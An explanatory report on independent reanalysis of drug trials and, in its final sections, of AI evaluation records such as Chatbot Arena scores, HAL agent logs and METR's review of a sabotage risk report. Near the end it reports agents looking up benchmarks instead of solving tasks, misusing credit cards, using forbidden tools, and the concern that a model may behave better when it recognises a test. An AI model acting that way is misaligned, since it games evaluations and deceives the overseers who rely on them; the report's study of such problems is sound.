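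The estimate was fragile because few patients had heart attacks. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that with so few events, results can vary a lot with the statistical method. RECORD, a large company trial, was meant to resolve the question. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the trial's final hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), a range compatible with both a modest benefit and a serious harm. Critics also objected to RECORD's design. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes how researchers at Duke University reassessed the trial's data at the FDA's request and confirmed the original findings.

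Yale researchers, including YODA's leaders Krumholz and Ross, later requested the patient records through CSDR. In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported that they had requested data from 59 trials and could use 33, with 21,156 patients, in their main analysis. They analysed RECORD separately because it included follow-up outside the randomised trial. Most of the 33 trials had tested blood sugar control, so the study was strictly a secondary analysis, but it rechecked counts of harm that GSK had already supplied.

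The team also searched for trials without IPD and found 103 with usable summary data on heart attacks, covering another 23,683 patients. Summary data on deaths from heart and circulatory disease were also available for 103 trials, covering 22,772 patients. The table shows the odds ratios for rosiglitazone against any comparison treatment, excluding the RECORD trial. A ratio above 1 means more events on rosiglitazone.

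| Outcome | Trials with IPD | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four events below | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) | Not calculated |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) | Not calculated |
| Death from heart or circulatory disease | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |
| Death from another cause | 1.18 (0.60 to 2.30) | Not calculated |

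The clearest result is for heart failure, but the FDA had already warned about that risk in 2001 and 2006. The controversy had been about heart attacks, and the new data on those were still consistent with no effect.

### Heart attacks missing from the summaries

Wallach and colleagues could directly compare patient records with GSK's summaries for 29 trials that earlier researchers had analysed using the summaries. In 26 of them, the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. Three trials had the same number in both sources and one had fewer in the records. These counts add up to 30 trials rather than 29, and the article doesn't explain the extra one. The number of heart attacks in each trial is in an appendix, and the article doesn't give a total. The records contained fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease than the summaries in five trials and more in one.

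These discrepancies don't prove that GSK hid heart attacks. Wallach and colleagues identified heart attacks from lists of coded side effects, and may have counted terms that the people who prepared the summaries had left out. They acknowledge that they may have misclassified some events. But the numbers in the summaries differed from those in the records in nearly every trial, and outsiders had no way to discover this until CSDR opened.

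The extra heart attacks barely changed the estimated risk. Wallach and colleagues got broadly similar odds ratios whether they analysed the trials using the records or the summaries. If the summaries omit a similar share of heart attacks from both groups, the ratio between the groups stays about the same but becomes less certain. The records are therefore more important for counting heart attacks than for estimating how much the drug multiplied the risk.

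### Why the estimate depended on the data source

If the two sources agreed for the same trials, the fall from 1.17 to 1.09 must have come mostly from adding different trials. A rough calculation shows what those trials contributed. The intervals imply that the trials with IPD had about three quarters of the weight in the combined estimate. Pooling works on the logarithms of odds ratios, so

ln(1.09) ≈ 0.75 × ln(1.17) + 0.25 × ln(*x*)

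where *x* is the odds ratio in the trials without IPD. It comes to about 0.9, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4. On their own, these trials would have suggested a slightly lower risk of heart attack on rosiglitazone, though the interval is so wide that they don't contradict the others.

The trials without IPD also recorded far fewer heart attacks. About 0.35% of their patients had one, compared with 1.3% in the trials with IPD, although the typical trial lasted about six months in both sets. A few long trials could account for some of the difference. Wallach and colleagues suggest that researchers may have recruited healthier patients after the 2007 scare, or compared rosiglitazone with different drugs. Many of the trials without IPD were also small, and their articles described the methods too poorly to judge their quality. Some heart attacks were probably left out of the articles.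 Working out how much each factor contributed would require the patient records from those trials, which Wallach and colleagues didn't request because they thought small trials more than a decade old were unlikely to have usable files.

The statistical method mattered about as much as the data source. An odds ratio can't be calculated when one group has no events, so analysts often add half an event to every cell of the trial's results table. When the groups differ in size, this correction can make a treatment appear to have an effect. Suppose a trial gives rosiglitazone to 200 people and another treatment to 100, and nobody dies. After the correction, the odds of death are 0.5/200.5 in the first group and 0.5/100.5 in the second, so rosiglitazone appears to halve the risk. When Wallach and colleagues added trials with no deaths in either group, their odds ratio for death from heart and circulatory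 disease across all trials fell from 1.12 to 1.00.

When only the trials with IPD were included, the odds ratio for heart attacks ranged from 1.17 to 1.30, depending on the method. The highest figure came from the method Nissen and Wolski used in 2007 and was the only one that Wallach and colleagues marked as statistically significant. An earlier draft, posted by Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2019) under almost the same title, led with 1.25 for heart attacks and 1.39 for the combined outcome. The published article leads with 1.17 and 1.33, though its tables contain both sets of figures.

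Choosing 1.17 is a little hard to defend, because the team warns in the article that the type of weighting used to calculate it performs poorly when events are rare. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team also fitted a model that needs no added half-events, and got 1.27 (1.00 to 1.64). An increase of about a quarter is probably a better summary of the trials with IPD than 17%, but it's still uncertain whether the drug causes heart attacks.

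Better statistics won't remove that uncertainty. GSK had designed most of these trials to measure blood sugar over a few months, and they seem to have enrolled patients at low risk of heart disease. In 30 of the 34 trials with IPD, including RECORD, the team couldn't rule out that missing outcome data had biased the results.

### What each reanalysis added, and when

The paroxetine reanalysis was published 14 years after the article it contradicted, and the rosiglitazone analysis almost 13 years after Nissen and Wolski's warning. The lack of a data-sharing platform caused only part of the delay. Le Noury and colleagues submitted their plan within six months of GSK opening its platform and published less than two years after getting approval. The rosiglitazone analysis, however, appeared more than six years after the platform opened.

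These analyses appeared after the decisions they might have informed. In 2004 the FDA put its strongest warning on antidepressants because of suicidal behaviour in young people, and New York's attorney general sued GSK over its reporting of paroxetine trials in children. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. European regulators suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, and the FDA restricted it at about the same time. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013, after the reassessment of RECORD. The drug was still on sale in the US in 2020, but few doctors prescribed it.

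The paroxetine reanalysis gave doctors a peer-reviewed article to cite against the original, with a fuller count of suicidal events, but its conclusion on efficacy required only documents that GSK had already published. The rosiglitazone analysis depended much more on shared data, because outsiders could not have found the gaps in GSK's summaries without the patient records. However, it changed the conclusions less and left doctors' understanding of the heart attack risk roughly unchanged.

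The records might have been more useful in 2007, when millions of people were taking rosiglitazone and an FDA advisory panel had to judge its risks. GSK had the patient data from its trials then, but Nissen and Wolski had to work from the company's summaries.

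## Who pays for reanalysis, who gains from it and who must respond

Drug companies pay for most of the platforms, but outside researchers who use them to check a trial rarely get paid for it. They fit the work around their jobs, and often nobody has to act on what they find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, employs statisticians to reanalyse companies' data and must then make a decision.

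### What a check costs and what it earns

The US National Cancer Institute has published unusually detailed figures on the cost of sharing data. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, it spent about $290,000 building a site to share data from two cancer screening trials, and roughly $26,000 a month running it. Storing scans from one of the trials cost another $215,000 a year. In the site's first four years, 52 projects published at least one article. Excluding scan storage and researchers' pay for the analysis, the site cost about $30,000 per published project.

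The teams that Burgwinkel and colleagues organised spent several hundred hours analysing one rectal cancer trial. If an experienced statistician could do the job in 300 hours at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $30,000. Most of the early platform projects had no direct funding, so researchers or their employers had to cover costs like this.

Researchers who reanalyse trial data get little in return. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that universities still tend to reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and that people often question whether confirming a known result is enough for an article. A secondary analysis requires the same application, contract and wait as a reanalysis, but it produces something new to publish. A young researcher with access to a company's data would take a career risk by spending a year on a reanalysis.

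A doctor who looks up a trial usually can't tell whether anyone has repeated its analysis, even when a confirmation has been published. Burgwinkel and colleagues suggest that trial registries could link each trial to its reproductions, but nobody has settled who would add the links.

Reanalysis also benefits people who don't know it has helped them. Jim Slattery of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and his co-authors write in *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (Koenig, Slattery and colleagues, 2014) that patients who get better treatment because of released data don't know why, while anyone harmed by the release is identifiable and can complain. Regulators therefore hear much more from the second group.

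YODA bans the use of its data for commercial purposes or litigation, which excludes the people most likely to pay for a reanalysis, such as rival manufacturers and lawyers for injured patients. This leaves mostly academics who are curious about a trial or already suspicious of its results.

Health insurers and public health services seem the most promising funders, because they pay for drugs that don't work as advertised. The reviews Medtronic commissioned cost about $147,000 per trial. At that price, checking two main trials for each of the roughly 50 new drugs the FDA approves in a typical year would cost about $15 million. That is a lot for a university department but very little compared with what insurers spend on new drugs.

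### Objections from trialists, companies and regulators

Some statisticians think routine checking is a waste of their time. Burgwinkel and colleagues quote the researchers behind a large British trial of whether culling badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. These researchers published their data and hoped others would use it for new questions, but they called independent replication before publication "a misuse of relatively scarce expertise". A later reanalysis of the same data got substantially different results. This case undermines the idea that competent people can be trusted to check themselves, though it doesn't show that every trial needs a second statistician.

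Trialists have also complained about fairness. In 2016 two editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, described a fear among researchers that "research parasites" would live off other people's data and might even use it to disprove the original findings. The complaint has some merit for secondary analyses, because a doctor who spent eight years running a trial may reasonably want the first chance to write the follow-up papers. But it is not a valid objection to reanalyses, because checking a finding involves trying to disprove it.

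The most serious objections came from regulators. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, agreed that trial data should not count as a commercial secret, but gave several reasons not to simply post them online:

- **Privacy.** Someone might identify a patient, especially in a trial of a very rare disease.
- **Hidden motives.** Academics want attention and promotion, and a new side effect is easier to publish than a null result. In the regulators' view, "ego trumps money" more often than not.
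- **False alarms.** A misleading paper could lead patients to refuse a vaccine or stop taking a drug they need.
- **Rivals.** A competitor could use the data to attack a product.

Eichler and colleagues also asked whether independent researchers would accept the kind of inspections companies face. It's a good question because published projects often depart from the plans in their YODA requests.

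YODA's record is reassuring so far. In his April 2024 talk, Ross reported no breaches of patient privacy, no spurious safety findings that had attracted attention or disrupted care, and no use of the data for commercial purposes or litigation. Ross co-directs YODA, so he isn't neutral, and he may not know about every misuse. But a false safety scare about a Johnson & Johnson drug would be hard to hide, and the company would have good reason to publicise it.

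The bigger weakness is the small number of relevant cases. Researchers had published 119 articles from YODA data by then. If each article had an independent chance of causing a scare, a record of no scares would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to 2.5%. Most of those articles weren't about safety, so the limit for safety reanalyses is much higher. YODA also requires a proposal and a contract, so its record supports controlled access rather than posting data online.

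Slattery gave other reasons to expect few extra false alarms. Regulators already deal with many. From 2009 to 2012 the EMA's drug safety group reviewed 7,557 possible problems, of which 185 (about one in 40) were genuine issues that needed further work. In 2012 the EMA's database received 34,174 reports of side effects from clinical trials and 536,228 from ordinary use, so trials would probably produce only a small share of the alarms. Trials also have comparison groups, which make it easier to tell a drug's side effects from problems that patients would have had anyway.

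Withholding trial data can also cause false alarms, because outsiders then have to work from company summaries, as they did with rosiglitazone in 2007. The Study 329 team published its coding and programs, and requiring other reanalysts to do the same seems a better protection against hostile reanalysis than trying to select researchers without opinions.

### The FDA's reanalyses

The FDA checks companies' analyses as part of its drug reviews. An archived guide to the process, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, explains that a review "is likely to involve a reanalysis or an extension" of the company's work. For example, a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients to count and test the drug's effect again in a different group. If the result changes, the reviewer is likely to ask a statistician to reanalyse the data. *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*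 (Turner, 2005) adds that reviewers go back to the original protocol to check that the company didn't invent its hypothesis after seeing the results. Companies pay part of the cost of review through application fees, but they can't choose the reviewers or refuse them the data.

These reviews reveal problems that journal readers can't see. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes how Chinese cancer researchers compared the FDA's findings on three drugs with the published articles.

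The FDA was concerned that patients without a variation in their BRCA genes might do worse on olaparib, a prostate cancer drug, and approved it only for patients with the variation. In the sotorasib trial, everyone knew who was taking which drug. The FDA found that the investigators' readings of scans had favoured sotorasib, and that the company had triggered rereadings that changed the interim results. With ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy, the FDA found a higher rate of fatal adverse events in the first 90 days after treatment started.

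All three drugs had gone before an FDA advisory committee, as only a minority of new drugs do, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how common such problems are. But each trial had met its main goal, and repeating the published analysis would probably have confirmed that. The FDA found the problems by using the same data to answer different questions, as researchers do in a good robustness check.

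Few doctors hear about this work. The FDA posts its reviews of approved drugs, but Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard told Craven that few people know how to find the minutes of advisory meetings. Ross suggested that the National Library of Medicine could index the reviews, so that a search for a drug would lead to them. He was less keen on publishing them as journal articles, partly because companies had supplied the data for drug approval, not publication. Indexing sounds like the cheapest improvement, because taxpayers and companies have already paid for the analysis.

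The FDA's capacity is less secure than it was. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It's unclear how many of those jobs were for statisticians.

### Europe's pilot

European regulators have traditionally relied on the company's own analysis. They could ask for patient data, but Koenig and colleagues explained in 2014 that the regulators had few statisticians to analyse it. The EMA began a pilot with structured patient data in 2022, and companies and national review teams take part voluntarily.

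The pilot had covered five applications by December 2023. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reports that 83% of the participants surveyed saw some benefit in having the data from the start. Reviewers could answer some questions themselves instead of sending them to the company. They thought statistical reanalysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose balance of benefit and risk was disputed. Ninety-three percent saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect. The main obstacle was a shortage of people with the right skills, especially in statistics and programming.

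These opinions come mostly from people who chose to take part, and the summary of the results doesn't mention any application in which the reanalysis contradicted the company. The companies also volunteered, and one that was worried about its data would probably not have joined.

The pilot has since grown. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) lists ten applications, four of them for cancer drugs, and EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026) counts thirteen by December 2025. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from an April meeting, describe a "clear added value" for judging both efficacy and safety. The pilot was due to run until the end of 2026.

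A new EU law will make companies submit electronic trial data with most first applications for EU-wide approval. EU negotiators agreed on the law in December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), and the main regulation will apply two years after it enters into force, so the requirement can't start before 2028. Regulators will decide how much of the data to analyse. Psarelli expected them to concentrate on complex cases and on companies that don't cooperate. The requirement won't give outside researchers any new access to the data.

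### The Harvard Six Cities study

A well-known commissioned reanalysis comes from air pollution research. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this result, along with a larger study by the American Cancer Society, to justify new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data. Harvard refused to release them because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

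Harvard and the cancer society instead asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute, a non-profit, gets its core funding in roughly equal shares from the EPA and the motor industry, so both sides of the dispute were paying. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and appointed a separate panel to review the team's work.

Krewski, Burnett and colleagues published their *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* in 2000. They compared a sample of the Harvard data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the main analysis. Some participants' follow-up had been cut short in the files, but correcting this changed the result only from 26% to 28%.

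They then tried many other models and added new variables. The link between pollution and deaths remained, though it was stronger among people with less education. In the cancer society's data, sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, so fine particles may not have been the only cause.

Krewski's team could check more than a platform user can, because it saw the original records as well as the database. It also had funding, a loose deadline and a regulator waiting for the result. But the reanalysis didn't satisfy everyone. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data weren't public, of which the Six Cities study was one of the best known. Opponents who want to see the data themselves may not accept someone else's reanalysis, however carefully the two sides chose that person.

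### Who has to answer a reanalysis

Under a 2007 US law, the FDA must notify a drug's manufacturer when the agency learns of new safety information that it thinks belongs on the label. The company then has 30 days to propose a change or explain why it disagrees. The law counts a new analysis of old data as new information, so a reanalysis could start this process. But the FDA first has to find the reanalysis convincing, and the law doesn't require it to investigate every published reanalysis.

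Anyone can send the FDA a formal petition. The agency must respond within 180 days, though it may say only that it needs more time. Koenig and colleagues describe European regulators as responding to safety concerns that come from independent research, the regulators' own databases and doctors' reports.

The duties to respond are much weaker if a reanalysis finds that a drug works less well than its maker claimed. The FDA can withdraw approval when new evidence shows that a drug isn't effective, but a smaller benefit than advertised is rarely enough for that. No general rule requires the company to reply publicly.

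Journals have guidelines on responding to criticism, but no legal duty to respond. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells editors to ask authors to respond to substantial criticism. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct and errors, recommends that editors consider retraction when clear evidence shows that findings are unreliable. Neither body can make a journal decide by a fixed date, and the journal that published Study 329 took ten years to attach even a vague notice to the article.

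Reanalyses seem to get a quick response when somebody already has a decision to make. The FDA lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone after a reassessment it had requested, and the EPA needed to know whether its pollution limits rested on a sound study. An outsider who reanalyses an old trial on their own initiative usually has nobody waiting for the result. Journals could remedy this by promising, when they publish a trial, to respond to any peer-reviewed reanalysis within a set time, such as six months.

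### Whether the threat of a check deters bad reporting

Supporters of data sharing can argue that it improves trial reporting even if nobody requests the data. A company that knows outsiders might request its data may report the trial more honestly, just as people who fear an audit may fill in their tax returns more carefully. If so, judging the platforms by the number of published reanalyses would badly underestimate their value.

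The size of this effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company cares only about money and expects a flattering article to earn it an extra $50 million. CSDR's figures gave the earlier estimate of about one published reanalysis for every 700 listed trials. At that rate, even if discovery cost the company $3 billion, the size of GSK's whole 2012 settlement, the expected loss would be only about $4 million, and the company would still profit from the article.

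This calculation understates the chance of being caught, because outsiders are more likely to check a suspicious trial than a routine one. If the chance were one in 20, the expected loss would be $150 million and honesty would be more profitable. But the calculation also overstates the penalty, because a reanalysis rarely leads to a loss that large, and its findings may come out after the patent has expired. The FDA's review is probably a much stronger deterrent for the trials it covers, because the company knows the FDA will check them.

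There is little direct evidence on whether the prospect of reanalysis changes how companies behave. Ross says that Johnson & Johnson now runs all its trials with the intention of sharing the data, but he lists this as a gain in efficiency. It could mean only that the company writes suitable consent forms and uses standard file formats. Selective publication fell after the 2007 US law on trial registration, which suggests that exposure can change behaviour. However, registration is compulsory and anyone can read a registry in minutes, whereas a platform user has to wait months for the data and then analyse it.

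Researchers could test whether data sharing deters selective reporting by comparing journal articles with full study reports, as a German agency once did for 101 trials. If it does, the gap between the two should shrink for trials that began after a company promised to share data, and shrink less at companies that hadn't yet promised. The comparison with other companies is essential because journals and lawmakers were tightening their rules at the same time.

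An experiment would be more convincing. A funder or a group of companies could pick half of its new trials at random and tell those teams, before they analyse anything, that an outsider will repeat their analysis. If those teams then changed their primary outcomes less often and reported more side effects than the rest, the warning alone would have caused the difference.

### AI tools as reanalysts

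AI has made the analyst's work in checking a study much cheaper, at least when the data and code are open. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to test the robustness of ten published papers in information systems, finance and economics. Computing cost $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and the agents typically worked for about three hours. At the median price, checking all 8,711 trials listed on Vivli would cost about $490,000, a fifth of what Medtronic paid for reviews of its 17 trials.

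Reanalysing trials would cost more than that in practice, because all ten papers came with replication materials and companies rarely share their code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce social science results without the original code. More than 40% of the figures the best models produced were exact matches, but reproducing whole papers reliably was still difficult. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) set 93 tasks from 12 research areas, and the best agent fully reproduced 13. Many of those tasks required scientific simulations, which a trial reanalysis doesn't need, and AI is improving so quickly that these scores will soon be out of date.

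The closest medical test used a US cancer registry. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) split the results of 20 papers based on the registry into 2,190 separate claims. Their AI agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims. It then varied the analysis and found choices that might matter in 9.5% of the findings it had fully reproduced, which it flagged for experts to examine. Dividing the work this way seems sensible for trials too, since experts' time is the scarcest resource.

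Registry data, however, come from ordinary care rather than an experiment. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the AI model Claude on the records of 7,802 patients with an eye disease to find which stages of an analysis need expert oversight. Those records weren't trial data either. In March 2026, Burgwinkel and colleagues knew of no documented case in which AI had fully reproduced a clinical trial's published findings. There still seems to be no published case of an AI agent fully reproducing a trial's findings with company data from a platform.

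AI reanalysis can also be biased toward the original result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), AI reanalyses reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for human reanalyses of the same work. The AI's estimates were also closer to the published results than to those of the human reanalysts. The AI may have followed the original methods more faithfully, or its training data may have included the articles, which would make it less likely to reach a different answer. Testing AI agents on trial data with planted errors would show whether they can catch them.

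Cheap analysis also gives regulators more reason to worry about false alarms. Someone who wants to attack a drug could have an AI agent run a thousand defensible analyses overnight and publish only the result that looks worst for the drug. The obvious protection is to require analysts to publish all their results, so readers can see whether the alarming one is typical.

None of this shortens the wait for data. Platforms that forbid downloads are also unlikely to let researchers send patient records to an AI company's servers, so researchers could use a capable model only if the platform provided one inside its secure research environment.

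## Outside reanalysis of AI developers' test records so far

AI developers, like drug companies, test their own products and publish the results. Outsiders could reanalyse the detailed records of these tests, sometimes within days. But the most revealing reanalysis so far used records that independent researchers had made public. When developers have opened their own records, they have decided what outsiders could see and kept the right to cut confidential material from the resulting reports.

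### What an AI test leaves behind

A developer usually tests a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Staff choose the settings, such as which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Software gives the model each task and saves a transcript. A grader (a program, a person or another AI model) scores each transcript according to written instructions. The developer combines these item-level results into an overall score and usually publishes it in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

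Most of these records have a rough counterpart in a clinical trial.

| AI test | Clinical trial | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Task list, settings and grading instructions | Protocol and statistical analysis plan | A developer can try several settings before choosing which to report |
| Transcript | Case report form | A transcript contains the model's own output, while trial staff often record their reading of a scan or symptom |
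| Item-level results | Analysable dataset | There are no patients to identify, but publishing the questions can spoil the test |
| Crashed or ungraded runs | Patients who dropped out | A developer can repeat a crashed run |
| System card | Clinical study report | Developers write system cards for the public, while sponsors write study reports for regulators |

Because a transcript contains the original output, outsiders can grade it again under different rules. Masters, Liu and Albrecht did this for several benchmarks in *Rollout Cards* (2026). On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, the same outputs gave a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition of passing and 13.3% under another. They also audited 50 popular software projects for training and testing AI. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the overall score, which is like a trial report that doesn't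 mention dropouts.

The biggest difference from a drug trial is that anyone with access to the model can run the test again, whereas nobody can repeat a trial on the same patients. But developers retire models, and outsiders can't test models used only inside the company. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) add in *Every Eval Ever* that the same model can give different outputs through different providers, and estimate that rerunning the tests whose results they have collected would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rerun also shows only what the model does now, so checking whether the developer reported its own test accurately requires the original records.

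### How picking the best result raises a score

Suppose a developer trains several variants of a model, and each variant has a 50% chance of getting each question right. On a 100-question test, a variant should score about 50%, though luck typically shifts this by about 5 points. If five variants score 44%, 48%, 50%, 53% and 57%, and the developer publishes only the 57%, readers will think the model is better than it is. The more variants the developer tests, the higher the best score will be on average.

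| Variants tested | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 27 | 60% |

Running one model 27 times and reporting the best run would have the same effect. On a fresh test, the winner would score about 50% again.

Real variants also differ in ability, so some of the gain is usually genuine. If their true abilities vary about as much as luck does, the top scorer of ten will get about 61% on average and would get about 55% on a fresh test. The developer was right to pick that variant, but the published score still overstates its ability by 5 or 6 points. To correct for this, an outsider needs to know how many variants the developer tried, and preferably how each one scored.

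The number of attempts also affects a model's score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A score that counts any success in five attempts is valid, but readers can't compare it with a score based on one attempt.

### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators calculate each model's score from these votes.

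*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The team didn't need permission for most of the data, because the operators had already published it. They added some private records, as well as contests they had collected from the site. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

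"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, let some developers test many variants privately and reveal only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of the year. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.

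The records didn't include the private variants' final scores, so the team ran an experiment. It submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their uncertainty ranges overlapped. Judging by the published ranges, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. On average, the higher score of two identical copies would be about 6 points too high.

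LMArena had a stronger case against the team's simulation of larger gains, because the result depended on an assumed spread between variants. The paper's figures also conflict, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. That is probably closer to the effect of luck alone, though 11 points could still lift a model a few places when four models are within 17 points of each other.

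LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by its first response, which didn't address developers' ability to pick the best of dozens of variants and hide the rest.

Arena's operators have since changed how they label scores, but developers may still test several variants before a release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026. The score of a model tested this way stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena also keeps public lists of changes to its methods and of retired models. It hasn't adopted the team's proposals to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three. New votes should remove most of the luck from a score, but readers still can't see how many variants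 did worse.

Arena has released records to settle a dispute at least once. In April 2025 it published more than 2,000 individual contests involving a Llama 4 model, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters, and promised to add the version Meta had released publicly.

### A reanalysis of public agent logs

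The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They published all the logs. When they read the logs with the help of AI, they found problems that an overall score would not have revealed. Some agents had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

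Liu (2026) reanalysed these logs in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* without running any models. In one HAL benchmark, an agent must change flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL had run nine models on it with two kinds of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and steers it through a task. On tasks that involved the reservations database, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than one designed for the benchmark. Readers could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents were worse at such tasks.

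The gap came from the grading. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often ended conversations in a way that didn't count as a formal ending. HAL had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's runs but only 51% of the general-purpose scaffold's, and had recorded the ungraded runs as failures. This was like a drug trial counting dropouts as failures when one group had lost half its patients and the other almost none. Liu replayed the agents' stored actions and applied the benchmark's own rules to every run. The general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the overall gap.

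Most of that gain came from tasks that only required the agent to look something up. The agent passes these whenever it leaves the database unchanged, even if it did nothing useful. On tasks that required a change, the rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The correction is still fair, because the specialised scaffold had already received the same easy passes. But the general-purpose scaffold remained behind for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, so the reanalysis doesn't prove that the two are equally good.

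Liu found two other errors in HAL:

- **Double-counted costs.** At least 44 of the leaderboard's rows listed twice the real cost. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.
- **The grader's actions in the transcripts.** To check an answer, the grader carried out the correct actions itself, and the software saved them as the agent's. This affected 68% of 2,334 public records of the airline test. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools at all, but its record showed the complete correct solution.

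The second error is a warning to anyone who treats a transcript as a perfect record of what a model did.

Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. By 7 October, HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard, which now describes the general-purpose scaffold's scores as a lower bound. They responded far faster than the journal that published Study 329, which took ten years to add a vaguer notice. But by early November they had not corrected the scores or costs.

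Regrading can also create errors. Liu regraded old transcripts from another benchmark, τ²-bench, with the benchmark's newer official software. The software misread the type of four files and gave no error message, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A less careful reanalyst could have reported that the original scores were badly inflated.

Liu's search took a few days and required no application, while outsiders usually wait months for data from a drug trial. Researchers have also used public logs for secondary analyses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used 29,923 HAL runs, which by then covered 54 models, to study how reliable agent leaderboards are. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the public records of GAP, a tool safety test, and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe had still used forbidden tools.

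HAL's logs, however, come from independent researchers' own tests of the models. Reanalysing them checks those researchers' work, but gives little evidence about whether a developer's system card is accurate.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that assesses AI models, its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded the risk was "very low but not negligible".

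METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic shared: the full report, including five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The list doesn't include transcripts of Anthropic's own tests. METR drew on its own tests of the model, but it mostly checked a written argument, much as an outsider might check a clinical study report without the patient data.

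Under Anthropic's terms, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR reworded one minor point about the model's training and said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It hopes to avoid the general veto in future.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but found some of the evidence weak. Its main worry was that the model might recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Drug trials partly solve a similar problem by blinding patients, who can't adjust their behaviour to a treatment if they don't know what they are taking.

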